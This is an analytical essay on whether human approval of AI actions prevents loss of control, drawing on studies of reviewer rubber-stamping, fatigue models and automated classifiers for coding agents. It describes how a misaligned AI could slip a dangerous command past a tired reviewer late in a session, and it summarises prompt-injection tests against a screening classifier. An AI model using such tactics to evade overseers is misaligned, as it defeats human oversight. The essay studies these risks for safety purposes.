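# Does Keeping Humans in the Loop Lower the Risk of Losing Control of Advanced AI?

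## Human oversight, loss of control, and the argument that links them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can monitor, correct, block or reverse what an AI system does. In the best-known form, called keeping a human in the loop, a person must approve the system's output or action before it takes effect. Companies and governments recommend this for uses as different as medicine and office software, and many people draw the broader conclusion that AI will stay under human control as long as it assists people who approve its work.

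A coding assistant shows how keeping a human in the loop works. A developer types a request, such as to repair a fault in a company's payment software. A language model responds with text, which might be a command to search the company's files. The model cannot run the command itself, so the software around it, called a scaffold or harness, displays the command and waits for the developer's decision. If the developer approves, the scaffold runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next command. If the developer refuses, the scaffold does not run it. A single repair may take many such rounds, and control of the system depends on the developer's review in each one.

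### The basic terms

The phrase "human in the loop" has described several roles. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where human feedback becomes training material. The developer at the approval prompt may be doing all of these at once, while also trying to get the payment software fixed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists more roles, from setting the goal to investigating an incident afterwards. These roles give people very different amounts of control. The argument about loss of control depends on the narrow sense of the phrase, in which an action has to wait for a person's approval.

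A human on the loop has less control than a human in the loop, because the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. The coding assistant works this way when the developer lets it run commands without asking but watches, ready to stop it. If the developer steps away, the assistant keeps working, whereas with a human in the loop it would halt until the developer returned.

In assistive deployment, an AI system advises or drafts for a person who decides and acts. The coding assistant is fully assistive when it only suggests a command, which the developer then copies, edits and runs. With an approval prompt, the scaffold runs the command, but the arrangement is still assistive in a looser sense because the developer decides whether it runs.

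An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. The coding assistant becomes an agent once it picks its next command after reading the result of the last one. It is still an agent if it needs the developer's approval to run a command, because the assistant chooses which command to propose.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) sort systems into five levels by what the model decides and what people still decide. The right-hand column below applies these levels to the coding assistant.

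| Level | What the model decides | What people control | The coding assistant at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything | Explains an error message |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths to take | How each function works | Sends a request either to the search function or to the test function |
| Tool call | Which function to use, and with what inputs | What functions do | Picks the search function and the search terms |
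| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and with which step | Which functions exist | Edits, tests and edits again until the tests pass |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing | Writes a new script and runs it without asking |

An assistant that writes scripts and runs them freely belongs in the bottom row. If it must ask for approval before each run, Mitchell and colleagues call the same model semi-autonomous, because a person keeps some control. The level therefore depends on both the model and the setup around it, which a developer can alter by changing a setting.

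### What it means to lose control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, limits loss of control to severe cases, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A coding assistant that deletes the wrong folder does not qualify if the developer can restore the folder from a backup. An assistant that copied itself to outside servers and kept running there while its owners tried to shut it down might qualify. The distinction between "costly" and "impossible" matters when planning a response, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification of incidents on it.

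Experts disagree about how likely humans are to lose control of advanced AI. Some regard human extinction as a plausible outcome. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the abilities needed to escape control, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, which assumes that oversight will work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for a severe loss of control. The system must have sufficient capabilities and a propensity to use them against human control, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. Requiring human approval limits the coding assistant's permissions, so some of its opportunities depend on a person, but it doesn't change the assistant's capabilities or propensities.

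In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize most writers on the subject for defining loss of control without first defining control. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. On this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. Suppose a company uses a coding assistant, and its code becomes so tangled that its developers can no longer keep the payment system working. The developers have lost control of the system, even though the assistant has not gained it. Control also depends on which person or group is considered and at what level, so a developer can lose control of one program while the company keeps control of its business.

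The definition is useful for tracing causes, but it is broad. Chin and colleagues conclude that the potential for loss of control, by their definition, has existed for a long time and does not require anything close to superintelligence. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) records a similar concern about the term in general, since a chatbot that gets around one of its restrictions has technically escaped control, yet few people would worry about it. Speed and scale help distinguish the serious cases from the rest.

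Early writing on AI safety mostly pictured loss of control as a sudden event, with a capable system either under human control or not. Control can also be lost slowly, as people depend more on AI systems and take less part in decisions, until they could not regain control of those decisions if they tried. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a related distinction between active loss, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and passive loss, which results from heavy reliance on AI; its chapter on loss of control deals with the active kind. Passive loss can occur even when a human reviewer has approved every step. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) attributes it to competitive pressure and to strong trust in AI systems' decisions.

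Under the Institute for Security and Technology's definition, which appears in *Signals in the Noise*, control is lost when an operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state. A single company can lose control in this sense in an afternoon, for example if its coding assistant destroys the payment system and its backups. That would be a disaster for the company, but banks, suppliers and courts would go on working, and outsiders could cut the assistant off. Humanity loses control only when nobody can cut the system off. An organisation's loss of control could be the first step towards that, but usually would not be.

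Loss of control, defined broadly enough to cover all of these cases, is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily restore it. Most arguments for human approval stem from the fear that humanity as a whole will lose control. The evidence about how reviewers behave comes from single workplaces and experiments, so applying it to humanity as a whole always requires a further inference.

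### The case for assistive deployment

The argument starts from the premise that people can control an AI system's permissions more easily than its goals. Developers cannot fully predict how a model will behave after training, and it may acquire goals that conflict with their intentions, which researchers call misalignment. Testing may not reveal this because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, models now regularly recognize when they are being tested. But whoever deploys the system can require a person's approval for any consequential action, so a misaligned system can only propose such actions. If the coding assistant proposes sending the company's passwords to an unknown server, the proposal does no harm unless the developer approves it.

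Human approval can work without anyone knowing in advance how the system will fail. This is an advantage with agents because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper, developers build them to work flexibly and cannot list every possible sequence of actions, so someone has to judge the actions as they come. Frequent approval also lets people discover problems early. For example, a developer who refuses a strange command at the third step learns something about the assistant before it takes the fourth.

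Even an imperfect reviewer seems to help a good deal. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant proposes a destructive command once in 10,000 requests, and that the developer stops nine out of ten of these commands. A destructive command then runs only once in 100,000 requests. Reviewing each command takes a few seconds and cuts the danger by a factor of ten, provided that the developer is not more likely to miss the worst commands.

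The argument also applies to some extent to gradual loss of control, because people who keep making decisions stay in practice. If a company's staff have followed and approved each change an AI assistant made to the payment software, they should be able to switch the assistant off and continue the work themselves, though more slowly.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre turns this line of thought into a policy proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. He thinks people could not control a superhuman system of this kind because they could not understand or predict it, and he wants governments to prevent its construction. He would instead build "Tool AI", meaning systems that may be very powerful but do not combine all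 three properties, and whose builders keep them controllable in proportion to their power.

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay Keep The Future Human, gives examples of AI systems with one of three properties: autonomy, generality or high capability. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo is capable but narrow. Systems with two of the properties have more uses and carry more risk. Human control over such tools, in this scheme, requires that people be central to what the system does and not hand over important decisions. Where the system does act by itself, its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do, estimate the probability of failure and justify the estimate, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. The hope is that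 mathematical proofs will eventually provide this justification, for example by showing that a person can always shut the program down. At present such proofs work for quite short programs and simple properties.

According to the chapter, people can get "(almost) everything" they want from AI without AGI. Medical researchers with powerful tools would still speed up medicine. Cures would take longer to arrive than with AGI, which the chapter counts as a real drawback, but humanity could build AGI later if someone found a way to make it safe, and could not try again after a catastrophe. The chapter gives "a clear...maybe" as its answer to whether society can manage even the tools.

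Aguirre relies on human reviewers much less than the popular view does. Most of the safety in his plan comes from limits on the systems themselves, which governments would enforce through caps on the computing power for training and running AI, strict liability for developers who combine the three properties, and regulation tiered by risk. He would not consider a superhuman AGI safe just because a person had to approve its actions. Someone who adopts his idea of AI as a tool but drops the caps keeps the part of the plan that depends most on human attention.

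In their 2025 paper, Mitchell and colleagues start from products already on sale. They collected definitions, marketing claims, industry surveys, case studies and news reports about agents, and sorted the claimed benefits and harms under values such as safety, privacy and accuracy. They found that several risks grow with autonomy. At the lower four levels of their scale, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. But an agent that writes and runs its own code can open security holes that no developer foresaw. They conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents and that semi-autonomous ones offer a better balance of risk and benefit. Some people want fully autonomous AGI to help with climate change, hunger or economic growth. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even an AGI should leave some control with humans.

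All this conceptual work gives good reasons to expect more danger from more autonomy, but it does not compare the harm that agents do with and without a reviewer. The paper's historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and bomber crews ran to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is a good example of human judgement preventing a catastrophe, but a somewhat unusual one, because those people had a second source of information, which a developer who knows only what the assistant reports about its own command does not have.

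Mitchell and Ghosh have since become more worried about human oversight itself. Writing with Passi in 2026, they still regard it as critical for agents but argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of AI systems weakens the abilities that reliable oversight requires.

### Growth and extinction risk in one model

Economists have their own reason to care about this question. If the same AI progress brings both faster growth and a risk of extinction, society has to trade one against the other, and assistive deployment looks like a way to avoid this tradeoff. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper later published as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), sets out the tradeoff in a simple model.

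Using advanced AI for T years multiplies consumption per person by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate. Over the same T years humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction. One more year is worth having as long as the expected loss of life does not exceed the gain in consumption:

δ · v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

Here u(c) is the utility of consuming c, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. By the usual estimates, a year of life in the United States is worth around $250,000, and consumption per person is around $40,000, so v(c) is about 6. v(c) rises as people grow richer, since they have more to lose. Society should stop using the AI when v(c) reaches g/δ.

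Jones sets g at 10 percent and tries two values of δ, which he describes as "completely made up". At an extinction risk (δ) of 1 percent a year, g/δ is 10, and the AI should run until v(c) has risen from 6 to 10. If utility grows with the logarithm of consumption, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the chance of extinction is about one in three. If the value of extra consumption falls faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2), the AI should run for only four and a half years, with a 57 percent gain in consumption and a 4 percent risk of extinction. At 2 percent a year, g/δ is 5, which is below v(c)'s starting value of 6, so society should not use the AI under either assumption about utility.

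The simple model has no reviewer, but it can easily express the argument for assistive deployment, in which human approval is supposed to lower the yearly risk δ a lot and growth g only a little. In the logarithmic case, suppose approval halves the yearly risk from 2 to 1 percent and slows growth from 10 to 8 percent. The best period of use then rises from zero to 25 years, and consumption rises about sevenfold. If approval instead slows growth to 5 percent, g/δ is back at 5 and there is nothing to gain. The slower growth that review causes therefore matters as much as the reduction in risk.

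In the model, false confidence in a safeguard can also increase the risk of extinction, so claims that a safeguard works need care. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, society doesn't use the AI and faces no risk from it. At 1 percent, with growth at 10 percent, society uses the AI for 40 years and knowingly accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If people wrongly believe that human approval has lowered the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, they will use the AI for 40 years and face a 55 percent chance of extinction, which they would have avoided had they known the true risk.

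Some supporters of tool-like AI would reject the model's starting point. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) criticize economic growth as a goal for wealthy countries. They also favor tools over agents, but they think advanced AI is more dangerous when it is developed in an economy built around growth, so they see growth as part of the problem that tools should help solve.

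### The six premises

For human approval to keep AI under control, six things have to be true.

1. Attention: the reviewer examines what he or she approves. The premise is false if people approve out of habit. One sign would be developers who accept long commands in less time than it takes to read them, and another would be developers who let through errors that someone has planted as a test. Approving without examining is rubber-stamping.

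2. Independence: the reviewer reaches a judgement that could differ from the machine's. A developer may read every line and still reason that the assistant is usually right. Automation bias is the habit of giving a machine's advice more weight than the available evidence warrants. If careful reviewers accept wrong advice that they would have rejected had they worked the problem out alone, the premise fails.

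3. Retained skill: the reviewer keeps the ability to judge the work after years of letting a machine do it. Deskilling, which means losing a skill or never gaining it because a machine does the work, would make this false. The thing to look for is a decline in what experienced developers can do unaided, or a generation of new developers who never learn to find a fault without the assistant.

4. Checkability: a competent and attentive person can tell good work from bad at this level of difficulty, in the time available. Here the trouble would lie in the work and not in the reviewer. If an expert at the top of his or her powers cannot distinguish a sound change to the payment software from one with a well-hidden flaw, then approval carries little information, however conscientious the expert.

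5. Persistence: the arrangement stays assistive. It is false if organisations tend to remove the approval step once it becomes a nuisance, or to give the assistant more tools and longer tasks until it is an assistant in name only. There is an obvious motive. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main attraction of agents, which is that they work by themselves; some writers go further and argue that tools tend to become agents. Law can push the other way, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems. Nor does the change have to be gradual. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among the routes to loss of control a deliberate human decision to release highly agentic systems.

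6. Coverage: dangerous actions reach a reviewer before they take effect. A prompt before each command covers commands, and harm may come by another way, for example through a program that the developer approved last week and that does something unexpected today, or through a different AI system to which nobody attached a prompt. Timing matters as well. If an agent has already done something irreversible when it asks, then in the terms of *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* the person is receiving a notification and has no control over the action.

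None of these conditions has to hold perfectly. Attention, independence, retained skill and checkability together determine the catch rate, which is the share of dangerous or wrong items shown to a reviewer that the reviewer stops. Persistence and coverage determine how many of the dangerous items reach a reviewer, and measuring the catch rate cannot reveal a failure in either. If four in ten destructive commands never appear on a developer's screen, a developer who stops 95 percent of those that do appear stops only 57 percent of all destructive commands.

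## Rubber-stamping: approval without review

A developer rubber-stamps a coding assistant's command when, after forty commands that were fine, they approve the next one without reading it. The session record looks the same as it would after a careful review, because in both cases a prompt appeared and a person answered it.

Automation bias differs from rubber-stamping because a reviewer who gives the assistant's judgement too much weight has still read the command. The biased reviewer might approve a doubtful command but refuse one that wipes the disk, whereas a rubber-stamping reviewer would approve both. Reviewers may be less prone to automation bias if they write down their own judgement before seeing the assistant's advice, but this doesn't help if they don't look at what they approve.

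### How approval becomes a habit

A coding assistant asks for permission many times a day, and nearly all of its requests are harmless. If one command in 10,000 is destructive, as in the earlier example, and reading a command properly takes 15 seconds, a developer who reads every command will spend about 42 hours reading for each destructive one.

Reading a command delays the repair immediately, because work stops until the developer answers, while the benefit is rare and mostly invisible. If the developer approves a harmless command unread, the work continues and nothing seems wrong. If the command was harmful, the damage may surface days later in another part of the system, and few people would trace it back to one approval. Developers therefore come to believe that reading makes no difference. For a single developer with a deadline, that may even be a sensible conclusion, so telling people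 to be more careful probably won't change much.

Many prompts also give the reviewer little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing problems with people's files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. One such prompt showed the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

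In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners who use these tools said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue or haste rather than growing trust. Of the 16 people in the user study of *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The sample is small, but people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

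### A dangerous command in front of 1,053 people

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reviewing. Users of Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But if one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.99 percent. To learn whether people are reviewing, someone has to show them commands known to be dangerous and count the refusals.

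Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study, and knew that they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval had no consequences, because only the text on the screen had changed.

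The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature that uses an automated classifier to decide whether a command may run. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
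|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier for each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers would have added so little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They refused 15 percent of the commands it blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed. That 5 percent represents six refusals, too few to measure the overlap well, but the overlap matters for any plan that relies on people to catch what a machine misses.

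Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline looks like fatigue or habit, but it explains only a small part of the result. If testers had kept up their early rate, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143 and still missed more than 870. They may have already been in the habit of clicking through prompts, failed to recognise the danger, or cared little about a machine that was not theirs. The vendor recorded their answers but not their reasons, so the 13.6 percent catch rate does not separate rubber-stamping from other kinds of error.

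The 13.6 percent catch rate may not hold for working developers. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans. It also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, since it reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans complete about 25 percent more code changes. The testers had nothing at stake, whereas developers working on their own projects would have more reason to read what they approve, although they would also be in more of a hurry. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts the main finding but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have run, and wants more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims. Still, the gap between human and machine is so wide that correcting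 for fairly large biases would leave the testers far behind.

People did much better in a different experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach and let the rest through, even though the conditions favoured careful review. The prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third deserved a refusal, so reading them was worthwhile in a way it rarely is for a developer. The two catch rates aren't directly comparable, because the people and the actions were so different. Some of the overreach in this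 study was also mild, and 30 of 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport. Still, the contrast suggests that attention depends heavily on how many requests people get and how often they should refuse one.

### Approvals and harm in everyday use

Anthropic's data from ordinary use support the same conclusion. Users of Claude Code reject only 3 percent of individual permission requests but 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. The same people evidently do exercise judgement when they face a larger decision that they can understand. However, many users probably reject plans because they want a different solution, not because they have spotted a danger, and Anthropic does not report how many dangerous plans they approve.

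Anthropic also compared actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm of at least this severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

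This comparison uses real work, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment about what caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The flagging could also distort the result. If the safety systems flag sessions in which the classifier merely blocked something, the auto mode group will include many sessions in which nothing bad happened, which will make its rate of harm look low. Anthropic gives the share of flagged sessions with serious harm but not the share of all sessions, so these figures don't show how often either mode leads to serious harm.

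### When more requests catch fewer dangerous actions

If attention runs out, a system that asks more often may be less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out with a simple model of a reviewer who tires. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the guard sends the rest to a person, which is called escalation. The person's reliability r depends on ℓ, the number of requests handled so far:

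r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s · max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer's capacity, C, is the number of requests he or she can handle before getting tired. After that, reliability falls by s with each request until it reaches a floor, r_min. Turan sets s at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2, so a reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, 60 percent at the 45th, and 20 percent from the 65th onwards.

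Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, 83 of which he labelled as needing approval or blocking. A dangerous action can get through because the guard lets it run or because the tired reviewer approves it. With a capacity of 25, the best setting escalated 64 percent of the actions, and 42 percent of the dangerous ones got through. Escalating everything let 57 percent through. Sending the reviewer 45 fewer requests would therefore stop about 12 more dangerous actions.

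The extra requests do harm because each one tires the reviewer, leaving less attention for any dangerous actions that come later. But the best setting still sent the reviewer most of the actions, because Turan's guard was poor at recognising danger.

No human reviewers took part in this. Turan says that the result follows from his assumption that reviewers tire, and that he also assumed the shape of the fatigue curve. Two thirds of the actions in his set were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. He also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, but Anthropic's testers missed about 83 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session.

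Anthropic's figures support the decline in reviewers' catch rate, which fell from 17 percent early on to 5 percent. If a filter approved most requests by itself and so kept reviewers at 17 percent, it could let 70 percent of the dangerous commands run without review, and the reviewers would still catch about as many as tired reviewers who saw everything. Asking less often can therefore easily improve on a very tired reviewer, but it can't raise the catch rate above that of a fresh one.

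An attacker can also exploit a reviewer's fatigue. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. Under a policy that escalated 88 percent of routine actions, the reviewer approved the malicious one 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless actions, and the rate approached 80 percent as the number of harmless actions grew. Under a policy that escalated 26 percent, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. An AI system working against its overseers could use the same tactic, proposing a dangerous command late in a long, boring session without having to disguise it. No experiment has yet tested people against an AI system that does this. In Anthropic's study, the timing of the dangerous commands was unrelated to how tired the tester was.

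### Code review when output doubles

Professional code review ought to be a better check than a permission prompt, because the reviewer has the relevant training and usually has more than a few seconds. A developer proposes a set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the company's software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

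The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer produced 44 pull requests, up from 21 in early 2025. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

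The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, and the growth came from approvals without any comment, which doubled. Given the growth in volume, the percentages imply that people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. But the number without a human comment roughly quadrupled, and the number with no human review at all grew about ninefold.

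An approval without comment is only a rough sign of rubber-stamping, since a reviewer can read good code closely and have nothing to add. Some evidence points against rubber-stamping. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored received about 9 percent more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to acceptance. He et al. also found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed and the rate of follow-up repairs both stayed flat.

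These results have at least two explanations. The automated reviewers may have made up for the missing human ones, or human review may have been catching few serious faults. The measures are also coarse, because a developer can reverse a change only after noticing a fault. They would miss faults that take a year to appear or that an AI system had deliberately concealed. The study by He and colleagues covered a single company with no limits on spending for AI tools, and its developers chose when to start using them. The pressure on reviewers, however, would arise wherever AI multiplies output and the number of reviewers does not keep up.

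### Insurance claims at 1.2 seconds each

Rubber-stamping can also be built into an organisation's procedures. The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, in which an algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments Cigna considered acceptable for that diagnosis. When the two did not match, the claim went to a company doctor to be refused. *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) cites former employees who said that doctors signed these refusals in batches without seeing patient records. Internal documents obtained by ProPublica showed that doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* (Becker's) quotes a former Cigna doctor who said "We literally click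 and submit" and that 50 refusals took ten seconds.

300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time at 1.2 seconds each, and would have taken 20,000 hours at four minutes each. In early 2022, Cigna's internal dashboards listed four minutes for a different kind of decision, the advance approval of expensive treatment. Some of its doctors objected that even this was too short. "We can't do these cases in four minutes," said one message from them, quoted in a later ProPublica investigation that the American doctors' organisation PNHP republished.

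Cigna replied that it had created the system to speed up approval of certain routine claims. After members of its health plans sued, the company said it uses technology to verify coding, according to The Hospitalist. On this view, the refusals were clerical corrections that needed no medical judgement. That may be true of many of them, but if so, the doctor's signature added nothing to what were nominally medical decisions.

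PxDx matched codes against a list and was far simpler than a language model, but the case shows a human approval step continuing for months after it had stopped working as a check. Feedback was weak here too. Former employees told the reporters that many patients would pay such a bill rather than appeal, so most wrong refusals would never have come back to the doctor who signed them. Unlike the developer at a prompt, these doctors got the habit partly from their employer, which had given them a tool for approving in bulk.

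### Fewer decisions and planted errors

Defenders of human approval can reply that all of this is an argument against badly designed review. One proposal is to ask people for fewer and larger decisions. A sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the assistant can do little damage, lets most commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that this cut prompts in Claude Code by 84 percent, a figure that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* repeats. Some products ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans, which suggests that people pay more attention to decisions of this size. But a plan describes only what the assistant intends to do, and an approved plan may include "clean up old files" without listing the files.

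Yan's experiment partly tested the effect of asking people for approval less often. In one version, an AI model approved eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to a person, including all seven that went too far. People in this group spent longer on each decision, about 12 seconds instead of eight. They blocked 53.9 percent of the overreach, which was no improvement on the 59.6 percent blocked by people who decided on every action. In a third version, people wrote their own rules in advance, and they blocked about 20 percentage points less than people who decided on each action. The experiment shows that fewer requests don't automatically lead to better judgement, but it provides little evidence about long sessions because 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

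Another proposal is to plant errors in the reviewer's queue. An organisation inserts a harmless fake, such as a command that appears to delete a database, and records whether the reviewer approves it. It can then measure a catch rate, which it cannot do with ordinary approvals because it does not know which real dangers reviewers missed. Reviewers who are told of their mistakes straight away also get feedback that normal work lacks. Anthropic used the method only for measurement, so its study does not show whether regular tests would make people more attentive.

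Measuring individuals this way is slow. If a developer answers 100 prompts a day and one in 200 contains a planted error, it would take about 200 working days to collect the 100 planted errors needed to estimate that developer's catch rate to within ten percentage points. A company with 50 developers could estimate their average catch rate just as precisely in four days. Planting errors more often would speed this up, but it would also interrupt people's work more and teach them to expect planted errors.

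Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tests automated checks on an AI system's answers to database questions. The checks that relied on an AI judge held back 70 to 90 percent of planted errors, but the system as a whole held back only 43.7 percent of the model's own wrong answers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best caught 71, the worst 30, and all of them together 93. The seven that nobody caught were all omissions, where Litvak had removed information instead of inserting a mistake. Both papers tested machines, but human reviewers could easily have the same trouble noticing omissions. A score on planted errors is therefore best read as an upper estimate, which makes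 a low score, like that of Anthropic's testers, harder to dismiss.

### Automated screening

The most direct response to rubber-stamping is to have a machine review the actions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that does this. Commands that can't change anything, such as file searches, run without a check, and so do edits inside the project's own folder. A separate language model checks everything else. It sees the user's messages and the proposed actions, but Anthropic leaves out the assistant's explanations so that the assistant can't persuade the classifier to approve something. A quick first stage only approves or rejects the action. If it rejects the action, a slower second stage reasons about the case before deciding.

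An early version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the assistant had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. The quick stage alone missed only 6.6 percent of these cases, but it wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions, which would bring back the interruptions the classifier is meant to avoid. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. Anthropic called the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for developers who carefully review every action.

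Screening this accurate greatly changes the reviewer's task. Suppose one of 10,000 requests is dangerous, and a classifier catches 89 percent of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks the same 0.4 percent of safe ones. If it sent every blocked request to a person, that person would see about 41 requests instead of 10,000, and roughly one in 46 would be dangerous. Reading them would take about ten minutes instead of 42 hours. In practice, Claude Code usually responds to a block by looking for another way to do the task, and it returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

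Outside testers have examined the classifier, though Anthropic commissioned the work and published the results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 percent of these attacks at first and 7 percent after Anthropic made improvements. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the assistant in a web page or file. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison doubts that any classifier could stop every such attack. For example, a software package might include instructions for the assistant to fetch model files with a command that looks normal but runs a malicious program.

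These tests are weaker evidence about an AI system that pursues goals of its own. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: too much initiative, an honest mistake, an attacker's instructions, or misalignment. It tuned the classifier to the first two because it had examples of those. The classifier also runs on one of the company's own Claude models, so the assistant and its checker may share blind spots from training, which would make the checker least reliable where it is most needed. A human reviewer doesn't share that training, which is a reason to keep one, provided the reviewer examines actions before approving them.

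### Control when another AI does the screening

Strictly speaking, auto mode does not keep a human in the loop, because actions wait for approval from a classifier rather than a person. The user still has some control, and can say which servers the classifier should trust, add rules about what it must always block, and turn it off. This is control over policy, like that of a manager who does not read the department's letters. It can be effective if the manager finds out when the department goes wrong.

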